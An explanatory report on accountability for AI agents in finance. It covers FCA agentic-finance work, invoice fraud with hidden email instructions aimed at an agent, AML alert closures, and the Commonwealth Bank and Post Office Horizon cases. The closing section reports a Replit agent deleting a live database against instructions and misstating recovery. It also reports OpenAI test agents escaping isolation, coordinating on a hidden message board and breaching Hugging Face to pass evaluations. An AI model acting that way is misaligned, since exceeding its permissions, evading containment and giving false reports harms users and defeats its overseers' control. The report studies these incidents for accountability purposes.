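No court or ombudsman appears to have published a decision on a purchase like this one. The public examples from 2026 are mostly pilots. According to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* (2026), Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April. The UK payment company GoCardless writes in its *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) that it has joined an FCA live-testing group for agentic commerce. These pilots show that agents can complete payments, but not how a bank would decide a disputed one.

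The FCA began preparing for that question in 2026. In April, its chief data officer told a fintech conference that agentic commerce demanded "a fundamentally new approach" (Rusu, 2026, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*). In July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommended that the regulator "enable the foundations for agentic finance". Mondaq's *FCA Publishes Outcome Of Mills Review On AI-driven Change* (2026) says this work would include trust, permissions, authentication, data access and consumer control. Mills expects early concerns about accuracy to give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress as people delegate more.

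On 19 October the FCA announced guidance on AI and a plan to develop a framework for agentic finance with industry, other regulators and leading AI laboratories. The Paypers (2026) reports that the framework will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop and deploy agentic products in financial services.

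Signed mandates mainly address delegated authority, and partly address identity and execution. Accountability will be the hardest of the four if the framework is to cover badly chosen purchases, because the agent's provider holds the evidence about the choice and may not be a regulated financial firm. Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, although few know that the formal routes to recourse don't apply. The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on such advice.

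GoCardless wants identity, mandate, consent and revocability built into agent payments from the start. The company sells bank payments that compete with cards, so it has an interest in the rules. But revocability also matters to the customer. Under Regulation E, her liability for transfers made by someone she gave access to can depend on whether she has told her bank to stop accepting them, and it is unclear whether telling the agent to stop would count.

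### A supplier's changed bank details

A firm that uses an agent to pay its bills has more control over the evidence than a shopper does. Suppose a manufacturer receives an £18,600 invoice from its longtime packaging supplier, then an email saying the supplier has changed banks. The firm's agent enters the new account in the supplier record, matches the invoice to a purchase order and asks a finance employee to approve the payment. The screen reads, "Invoice matches order. Supplier details verified. Pay £18,600?"

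Fraud is common in this situation. The invoice may be genuine even if the email came from someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. "Supplier details verified" might mean only that the agent copied the account number from the email into the supplier record and then compared the two. An attacker could also hide instructions in the email that deceive the agent and shape the summary too.

A signed mandate might not reveal the change. AP2 identifies a payee by an identifier, a name and, optionally, a website, so a limit that allowed payments only to this supplier would not by itself specify which account receives the money.

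Before approving, the employee needs to see:

- the original email with the sender's full address, and the invoice itself, so that she is not relying on the agent's account of either;
- the old and new bank details side by side, with the accounting system's own entry showing when the record changed and which user or agent changed it;
- a note of a telephone call to the supplier, made by a named colleague on a number the firm already held before the email arrived;
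- the result of the bank's check that the name matches the account, including whether the answer was only a partial match or the check was unavailable;
- the purchase order and proof of delivery, which show whether the firm owes £18,600 at all;
- the payee, account number and amount as the bank has received them, because these determine where the money goes.

The telephone call matters most because the purchase order and delivery note can be genuine while the money goes to a thief. The bank's check may not catch this, since a fraudster may have opened an account in a name close enough to the supplier's to pass. A call to the number printed in the suspicious email would be worthless, so the note of the call has to record where the number came from.

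If she approves and the account belongs to a fraudster, the law may protect the firm less than it would protect a consumer. Regulation E protects only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. In the UK, a bank and a larger business can agree that regulation 75 will not apply between them. Even where regulation 75 applies, the employee did approve the payment, and regulation 90 treats a payment as correctly executed if the bank sent it to the account number it was given. The supplier has not received its £18,600 and can still ask for it.

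If nobody has telephoned the supplier, the employee can see that essential evidence is missing and reject the payment until someone calls. She does not have to work out whether the email is genuine.

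## Money-laundering alerts closed by an AI agent

When a bank's AI agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, the bank simply takes no further action, so nobody asks about it, whereas a supplier whose £18,600 has gone to a fraudster will ask where it is. The bank and its compliance staff still have to answer for closing the alert if the police later trace criminal money through the account.

### From alert to report

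Banks must watch their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering, the disguising of the proceeds of crime. Software applies rules to transactions and raises an alert when something looks unusual, and employees can also raise alerts by hand. According to court papers attached to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), analysts at the large Australian bank investigated each alert and passed anything potentially suspicious to senior analysts. The senior analysts decided whether to report it to the authorities and also checked the analysts' work. In the UK and the US, such a report is called a suspicious activity report. Analysts close most alerts because 90% to 95% are false alarms, according to a 2023 industry estimate quoted in The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026).

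Suppose a florist pays £31,000 in cash into her business account over nine days in March, at six different branches, and sends most of it to a company abroad. The cash may come from Mother's Day sales, and the transfers may be payments to a Dutch tulip grower. To find out, an analyst would compare the deposits with last March's, check when and where the florist made them, look up who owns the foreign company, and see whether the bank's other customers are paying it too.

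The analyst does not have to establish whether the florist is a criminal. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners use, leaves investigating the crime to law enforcement and calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment". Closing the alert can therefore be correct even if the florist turns out to be laundering money, if the information available to the bank gave no reason for suspicion.

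### Who answers for the decision

A UK bank appoints a nominated officer, who receives internal disclosures of suspected money laundering from staff and decides whether to report them to the National Crime Agency. Under section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the officer commits an offence if she knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to do so, and does not report it as soon as is practicable. The offence applies only if the information reached her through an internal disclosure and identifies the launderer or the location of the laundered property, or is likely to help find either. The maximum penalty, under section 334, is five years in prison, a fine or both.

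The words "reasonable grounds" mean that the officer can commit the offence without suspecting anything. Suppose an analyst sends her the florist's file, in which the agent has written "probably seasonal" above forty pages of deposit records. If she reads only the summary and does nothing, the records may still have given her reasonable grounds. She has a defence if she had a reasonable excuse, and the court must consider whether she followed any relevant guidance approved by the Treasury. It is unclear whether trusting an agent's summary would be a reasonable excuse.

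If the agent closes the alert, no disclosure reaches her, so section 331 does not appear to apply. She is therefore at greater risk of prosecution over the few files she sees than over the thousands the agent closes without her. She may still have to answer to the regulator for the system as a whole, including under the UK's senior managers rules.

An analyst who approves the agent's closures may be at risk too, because section 330 creates a similar offence for other staff. Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021), a law firm's commentary, reports that prosecutors had seldom used section 330, but that their new guidance allowed them to charge someone even without enough evidence that any laundering had taken place. If so, the analyst could face a charge even if nobody could prove that the florist was a launderer.

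In the United States, the main duty falls on the bank, which must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve laundering. It has 30 calendar days from first detecting facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. FFIEC explains that this period starts when an appropriate review concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the alert is raised. If an agent wrongly closes the florist's alert, the period does not start, so the missing report will not be on the bank's list of overdue reports.

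### What agents do and what a reviewer receives

Some agents now decide alerts themselves. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* describes an agent at Starling, a UK bank, that investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not published how many of these decisions people review. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig of the software company Flagright says the company's agents can close low-risk alerts without a person and clear a backlog of 100,000 in minutes. Sigma360 sells an agent for name screening, which compares customers with sanctions lists and news reports. According to Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025), each bank can choose whether the agent recommends a decision or closes the alert itself.

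Other products still require an analyst's approval. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* describes a group of agents that examine the customer's behaviour, transactions, profile and earlier alerts, then recommend a next step for an analyst to approve. FIS, a US banking software supplier, has built an agent on Anthropic's Claude models, and the agent cannot close a case until an analyst confirms the decision.

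The analyst who uses the FIS agent receives a recommendation and the reasons for it, with each statement linked to a source record, a document or an image of a cheque. If the agent writes that the florist's deposits also rose last March, the analyst can check last year's entries. This is much better than "photo checked", because she can compare the agent's account with an independent record. But the links support only what the agent included. If four other customers were paying the same foreign company and the agent never looked at their accounts, its summary would not mention them. A log of every search the agent made would help the analyst notice the omission.

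She also needs time to open the links. Nadig says an agent can cut an analyst's work on an alert from about five minutes to perhaps one. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the FIS agent, projects that it will cut the time for a first review by more than 90%. That would reduce Nadig's five minutes to less than thirty seconds.

### Why a wrong closure stays hidden

A customer who launders money has no reason to complain that the bank closed an alert. The victims of the original crime do not know that the alert existed, and they cannot find out whether the bank reported anything, because US law bars it from revealing whether a report exists. The authorities cannot correct a closure they never hear about, and a bank may not learn what happened to the reports it did file. The head of complaints in the earlier example could at least learn about some wrong refusals from the ombudsman.

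There may also be little written record of the closure. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which the US Treasury's financial crime bureau issued with four banking regulators, states that banks do not have to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually suffice if they choose to. FFIEC still asks examiners to check whether banks have procedures for documenting these decisions, but its manual refers them to the 2025 answers as the most current guidance. A note such as "Seasonal cash, consistent with profile" would probably be enough for the florist's alert, but nobody could use it a year later to judge whether the agent was right.

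Sigma360's dashboard tracks how often analysts override the agent, which is useful when analysts see every recommendation. But no analyst sees the alerts that the agent closes by itself, so a low override rate is not evidence that those closures were correct.

### Commonwealth Bank's missing reports

Commonwealth Bank made an error of this kind with ordinary software, long before AI agents. In May 2012 it introduced deposit machines that counted cash and credited it to an account immediately. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. The bank's software found these deposits by searching for two transaction codes, 5022 and 4013, and generated the reports automatically.

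In June the bank noticed that some cash deposits were causing an error message on its customers' banking website. To fix this, it introduced a third code, 5000, around November 2012, but forgot to add the code to the reporting software's search. For nearly three years the software kept filing reports for the two old codes but filed none for deposits with the new one.

The bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time. The transactions in those reports were worth A$624.7 million and made up about 95% of the reportable cash transactions through the machines in that period, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in the case, *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018). Of these transactions, 1,656, worth about A$17.5 million, were linked to laundering syndicates under police investigation.

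AUSTRAC discovered the failure by comparing two kinds of report. On 7 August 2015 the bank reported a suspicious matter that mentioned two large cash deposits. AUSTRAC could not find the separate cash reports for them and contacted the bank four days later. The software had processed every deposit it could find, so it showed no sign of a fault, and the missing reports were noticed only because a separate record mentioned the same deposits.

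The bank's monitoring software had a different fault. After the bank merged data from two systems in October 2012, the field that described an account as personal or commercial was blank for 778,370 accounts. Some monitoring rules depended on that field, so the software did not always raise alerts on those accounts as intended. The bank found this error itself in 2014 but took until October 2015 to fill in the field for every affected account. The Federal Court of Australia noted that the number of unmonitored transactions "cannot be known".

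In July 2016 the bank assessed the remaining laundering risk from its deposit machines as low. It took the suspicious matter reports that staff were filing about the machines as evidence that its monitoring worked. Those reports showed that monitoring caught some suspicious transactions, but not how many it missed. In June 2018 the court ordered the bank to pay A$700 million for all its contraventions, including the late cash reports.

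The missing cash reports were, in principle, easy to find. Anyone could have listed the deposits of A$10,000 or more in the bank's ledger and compared them with the reports. A bank cannot check its agent's closures this way, because the ledger does not record which transactions are suspicious. To check the closures, somebody has to investigate the alerts again.

### Checking a sample of closures

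In an invented example, a bank's agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are truly suspicious. The agent closes 9,500 alerts, including 20 that it should have escalated, and passes the other 500 to investigators. It is right about 99.8% of the alerts it closes, but it misses 10% of the 200 suspicious alerts. The 99.8% is unimpressive because an agent that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would be right 98% of the time.

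The bank does not know about the 20 mistakes. It asks a reviewer to reinvestigate 200 of the 9,500 closures, chosen at random. Each mistaken closure has about a 2.1% chance of being in the sample and a 97.9% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 are left out is roughly 0.979²⁰, or 65%. Even if the reviewer recognises every mistake she sees, she has only about a one-in-three chance of finding any. If she recognises only half, her chance falls to about one in five.

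If she finds nothing, the bank can use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. If a share *p* of all closures is wrong, the chance of a sample with no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

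For 200 checks, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, which allows for about 140 wrong closures among the 9,500. Suppose the investigators confirm that 180 of the 500 escalated alerts were suspicious. If the agent wrongly closed another 140, there would be 320 suspicious alerts in total, and the agent would have missed 44% of them. Finding no wrong closures in a sample of 200 cannot rule this out.

| Closures checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 20 | Wrong closures still possible if none found (95% bound) | Time at five minutes each |
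|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35% | About 140 | 17 hours |
| 500 | 66% | About 57 | 42 hours |
| 1,300 | 95% | About 22 | 108 hours |

A reviewer needs about 1,300 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and on average she would find fewer than three. The other 17 or so wrongly closed alerts would stay closed, unless the mistakes share a cause and finding one leads to the rest. Commonwealth Bank was able to find all 53,506 missing reports from the two AUSTRAC raised because every one had the same transaction code. An agent that misread a rule may likewise have repeated its mistake, and the bank could search for similar closures. If the mistakes have nothing in common, finding one will not help much in finding the others.

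### Choosing the riskier closures

A bank has a better chance of finding a mistake with 200 checks if it picks closures that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it puts 1,000 of the 9,500 closures into a high-risk group because they involve large cash deposits, transfers to certain countries or customers it has reported before. If this group contains 15 of the 20 mistakes, checking 200 closures from it at random gives the bank about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

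That figure depends on how many of the mistakes fall in the group the bank rates as high-risk. If the group contains only two, which is about what chance would produce, the same 200 checks have a 36% chance of finding one, hardly better than before. The worst case is when the agent and the risk score make the same error. Suppose the bank has wrongly recorded the florist's foreign company as a well-known wholesaler. Because of that record, the agent closes the alert and the risk score keeps the closure out of the high-risk group, so the reviewer will not see it, however carefully she works.

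Finding no mistakes in the high-risk group also doesn't limit how many there could be among the other 8,500 closures. The bank could check 150 closures in the high-risk group and 50 chosen at random from the rest. It would still have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 15 mistakes in the high-risk group. But if the 50 random checks found nothing, the error rate among the remaining closures could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, or about 510 mistakes. Money launderers may also learn to look like low-risk customers, so the random sample should probably be much larger than 50.

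A sample of closed alerts, however large, leaves out transactions that never raised an alert. The 778,370 accounts with a blank field would have been a problem even if the agent had made no mistakes. Starling had a similar gap before it introduced its agent. Until early 2023, it screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list, and the FCA later fined it nearly £29 million for this and other failings.

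### Human investigators make mistakes too

People were already closing alerts wrongly, and the Commonwealth Bank case supports this. Apart from its software faults, the bank admitted that it had filed 149 suspicious matter reports late or, in 51 cases, not at all. In 40 of the 149 cases, its transaction monitoring team believed that it didn't have to report a customer again within three months of reporting a similar pattern. In another 98, the bank misunderstood its duty to report information that came from the police. The judge found that the bank had repeatedly failed to report "obvious and very specific" patterns of structuring, which means splitting up cash to avoid the reporting threshold, even after identifying them. Analysts were also slow, and in one case took 18 months to review a customer after an alert.

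An agent could have cleared that backlog without tiring. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, the consultancy McKinsey found that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists. This is believable, and complete reports with links to the data would make a reviewer's work easier. But a report can cover every item on a checklist and still be wrong about the florist. McKinsey wants people to assess the findings and remain responsible for decisions.

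The 40 missed reports also show that people can make the same mistake repeatedly when they share a misunderstanding of the rules. An agent given the same instructions would presumably have repeated it faster. To compare agents and analysts fairly, a bank would have to give both the same past alerts, perhaps with a few planted cases whose answers it knows, and count how many suspicious ones each group closed. The published claims about speed and completeness do not measure this.

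US supervisors' answers of October 2025 do not mention AI agents, though a footnote preserves banks' ability to use "appropriately tailored automated monitoring systems". The answers generally favour less paperwork. In an accompanying statement, FinCEN quoted a Treasury official who wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity" and direct resources to the most serious threats. The supervisors wrote that their answers do not change existing legal requirements, but a bank might read the official's remark as encouragement to let agents close routine alerts.

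FFIEC's older manual is more demanding about automation. It says someone independent should validate the programming and effectiveness of a bank's monitoring system, and managers should be able to explain its thresholds. The manual was written for software that raises alerts, but the same checks would make sense for an agent that closes them. The manual also says banks shouldn't set alert volume solely to suit their staffing. With an agent to handle the extra alerts, a bank could lower its thresholds and investigate activity it used to ignore. It might then catch more laundering, but it would also have many more closures that no person had read.

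## The Post Office Horizon case and liability without access to records

A bank that doubts one of its agent's closures can investigate the alert again, because it holds the customer's records. The people who ran Britain's local post offices had to answer for a computer's figures without being able to investigate them in the same way. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was conventional software with no AI. Its faults made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the people running the branches and prosecuted many of them.

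Most of them were sub-postmasters, who ran a branch as their own business under a contract with the Post Office. The older standard contract made a sub-postmaster liable for losses caused by his own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses caused by his assistants. At the end of each accounting period he counted his cash and stock and compared them with the amounts Horizon had calculated from its record of transactions. If he had less than Horizon showed, the Post Office expected him to make up the difference.

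The subpostmaster's count was independent of Horizon, but it showed only how much was in the branch. He had to rely on Horizon for how much should have been there. He could print some reports, but Fujitsu kept the full audit record and only the Post Office could ask for it. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, so he had to telephone a helpline.

### One branch in Bridlington

Lee Castleton took over a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, in 2003. Early the next year Horizon began to show shortfalls. He paid the first, of about £1,100, himself, but more followed. He called the helpline 91 times. By March 2004 the total had reached about £25,000, and the Post Office suspended him and later sued him for the money.

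Castleton represented himself and argued that Horizon had created the shortfalls. In January 2007 Judge Richard Havery found against him. Havery held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to show they were wrong, which he could not do. Havery concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

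In the Air Canada case, the airline knew how its chatbot worked but gave the tribunal no evidence about it, and lost. The Post Office won against Castleton, and it had far better access to Horizon's records than he did. The outcomes differed because of who had to prove what. Missing evidence harms whichever side needs it, and Castleton needed records that the Post Office controlled.

Others went to prison. Peter Huxham, a sub-postmaster in Devon, served an eight-month sentence over a £16,000 shortfall. His marriage broke down, and police found him dead at home in 2020, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. The public inquiry linked 13 suicides to the scandal, and at least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had considered suicide.

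About 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. About 236 went to prison, and the Post Office wrongly suspended thousands of others or ended their contracts. By June 2025, compensation had passed £1 billion. The sub-postmasters were a moral crumple zone, since they took the blame for a system they had little control over.

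### What the 2019 judgments found

A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. The Post Office argued that the claimants had to prove that something was wrong with Horizon and that it had caused their shortfalls. The claimants denied that they had this burden and said they could not meet it anyway. In a preliminary ruling, *Judgment No.2 for case of Alan Bates & Others v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court remarked that this might turn out to be a modern *probatio diabolica*, or "devil's proof", a legal term for a demand to prove something that nobody could. He took no view on the question at that stage.

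He ruled on the contract in March 2019, in the High Court's *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (2019). A shortfall on Horizon was not enough to make a sub-postmaster pay. The Post Office had to prove a real loss of a kind the contract covered, and it had to investigate fairly before demanding money. A sub-postmaster who had disputed a figure with the helpline did not accept the debt by approving the accounts on screen, because he could not continue trading without approving them. If Havery had taken this approach, Castleton's signature would probably not have put the burden of proof on him.

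In December Fraser found that the Horizon software had been "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010 and "slightly more robust" from 2010 to 2015, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). An appendix to the judgment, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists individual faults and the years they affected branches.

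One of these faults is named after Dalmellington, the Scottish branch where it came to light in 2015. A sub-postmaster had recorded an £8,000 cash delivery, but the screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so its records showed a £24,000 shortfall although nobody had taken any money. Fujitsu then found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches going back to 2010. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected most of these incidents.

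Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. Under the older version of Horizon, some of these insertions could look as though someone in the branch had made them. Even the full audit record might therefore have misled a sub-postmaster about who had entered a transaction. A firm that relies on an AI agent's log needs to know whether the agent or the vendor's staff can alter it.

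### The presumption that computers work properly

English criminal courts once required proof that a computer was working. As the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded a statement in a computer-produced document unless the party relying on it met two conditions. There had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The computer also had to have been working properly at the relevant times, or, if it was not, the fault must not have affected the document or its accuracy.

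In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since 2000 the courts have instead presumed that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was.

The "may not" test was harder to meet than it sounds, because most of the relevant evidence was in Fujitsu's error records and in other branches' calls to the helpline. A sub-postmaster had to give a good reason to obtain those records, and the best reason would have been something in the records themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the party who has to challenge the computer is often the one least familiar with it.

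The presumption suits simple devices better than systems like Horizon. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from breath-test machines. Such a machine takes one kind of measurement, and the police can check it against a sample of known strength. Horizon connected thousands of branches and could fail in one while working correctly in nearly all the others.

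According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the Law Commission. Horizon prosecutions began in the year the presumption took effect. But the presumption does not fully explain the Horizon cases. Castleton's case was civil and was decided largely on his signature. In criminal cases the prosecution must disclose material that could undermine its case, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

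Section 69 might not have protected those defendants either if someone at Fujitsu had been willing to certify that Horizon worked. But the prosecution would have had to obtain evidence that it did, and the defence could have questioned whoever gave it.

### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, and gave accounting systems such as Horizon as an example. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely records, such as a text message or a photograph. An AI agent's log could contain both kinds of evidence. The customer's message about the coffee machine is recorded, while the entry "photo checked" is generated.

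Supporters of the presumption argue that it prevents delays. Prosecutors use digital evidence in a great many cases, and the Ministry of Justice warned that having to prove that every device works could delay those cases. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation but thinks it rests on a naive view of how computers fail.

The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Conservative peer Lord Keen asked what had become of the exercise, and Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest such evidence "without having proper access to the system". She called the government's planned change to court procedure a "quick fix" and wanted a fuller review of the presumption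 later.

In May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. Its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) describes the amendments as promoting compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer evidence. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. It signed a set of amended rules in June, but its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) does not mention computer evidence. The presumption appears to remain in force.

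The law could take a middle course between presuming that a computer works and requiring proof every time. When someone disputes a system's output, the party relying on it could have to disclose the system's known faults and who can alter its records. This duty would have given Castleton information he could use in his case, without requiring a certificate for every text message used as evidence. EU product liability rules take a broadly similar approach to disclosure in civil claims.

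The public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, covering the human impact and compensation. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* reports that its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, left his main conclusions about blame for later. He found that Post Office managers should have known about Horizon's faults but kept insisting that its figures were never wrong. The next volume had apparently not been published by the start of December 2026. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the police hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, more than twenty years after Castleton's suspension.

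Some sub-postmasters were convicted over shortfalls in Capture, a program that branches used before Horizon. Hansard records Lord Beamish telling the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it, and that campaigners had to piece the details together. The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture appeal. The woman convicted in that case had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome.

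### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Haynes Boone's *Return to Sender* notes that sub-postmasters had to use Horizon. A firm chooses whether to deploy an AI agent, and it can refuse to buy one whose logs it cannot open. In this way it is more like the Post Office, which chose Horizon and had a contract with Fujitsu. If the firm cannot explain a refund, it is at least partly responsible for not knowing the reason. A small shop may have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but it can still decide not to use the agent.

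The closer parallel is with the firm's staff and customers. The manager of the complaints desk may have had no say in buying the agent, and the bank customer who complained about £84 in fees had none. Suppose the agent notes that it searched the call recordings and found no promise of free card use. If the bank treats that note as conclusive and asks her to disprove it, she is in much the same position as Castleton. She also cannot see whether the agent has made the same mistake with other customers. Many sub-postmasters said the helpline had told them that nobody else was having problems, which they had no way to check.

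Horizon's faults were easier to investigate than an agent's are likely to be. Once Fujitsu understood the Dalmellington fault, it could reproduce the error and search for other branches with duplicate deliveries, much as Commonwealth Bank could search for its missing transaction code. An agent may decide two identical complaints differently, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. If the firm runs the complaint again and gets the right answer, it still does not know what went wrong the first time, so it depends more on a log made at the time. But only people with access to the system could reproduce Horizon's faults, and the Dalmellington fault still went unrecognised for five years.

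The presumption would also fit an AI agent badly. If accounting software is operating correctly and its inputs are right, its totals should be right, but an agent can operate as its vendor intended and still misjudge a photograph or misread a policy. Even if a court could safely presume that the shop's agent was working properly, it would still have to find out whether the coffee machine had arrived cracked.

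## Agent incidents at OpenAI and Replit, and how the facts were established

Castleton had to answer for figures he could not investigate because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. In three recent incidents, the company that answered for an AI agent's actions had built the agent and could see its records. Even with that access, OpenAI took more than a week in one case, and up to eight weeks in another, to learn that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

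### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from users' descriptions. By his account, posted on X as he worked, he had told the agent to make no further changes. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it.

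Lemkin found out about the deletion quickly because he was using the application, and most of the public evidence is his screenshots of the chat. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered for the deletion, calling it unacceptable and announcing that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

As with "photo checked" in the refund case, the agent could have written its answer without looking at the backup system. Lemkin could test the answer by pressing a button, but if he had believed it, he might have lost data that Replit still had.

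The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". The same agent had given the wrong answer about the backup and, unlike a clerk, it risked nothing by confessing. To find out why the agent deleted the database, someone would need the log of its commands and the instructions it was working from at the time.

### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of its systems and copied private data and code. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. These showed what the agents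 did on Hugging Face's systems, but not whose agents they were.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. One was the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI ran the tests in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face in search of information that would help them pass the tests.

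OpenAI had missed several chances to notice the problem. According to its technical report of August 2026, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a group of agents using a shared server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of that server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

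According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that point. Some of their colleagues knew about it, so the evidence was inside the company but had not reached the people who would have to answer for the result.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Neither company had identified the attacker from its own records, but the two companies'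 records matched. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

OpenAI then invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board by 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

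The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its staff. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy contained 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files that the researchers had to piece together. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read.

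They therefore had other AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided free. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only parts of it.

They also had to find out how much was missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, then a much larger set after they pointed out the gaps. They chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. AUSTRAC had found Commonwealth Bank's missing reports similarly, by checking one record against another.

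The researchers also learned from the larger set that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had helped to organise hundreds of others. They had previously taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

### What the investigators could not settle

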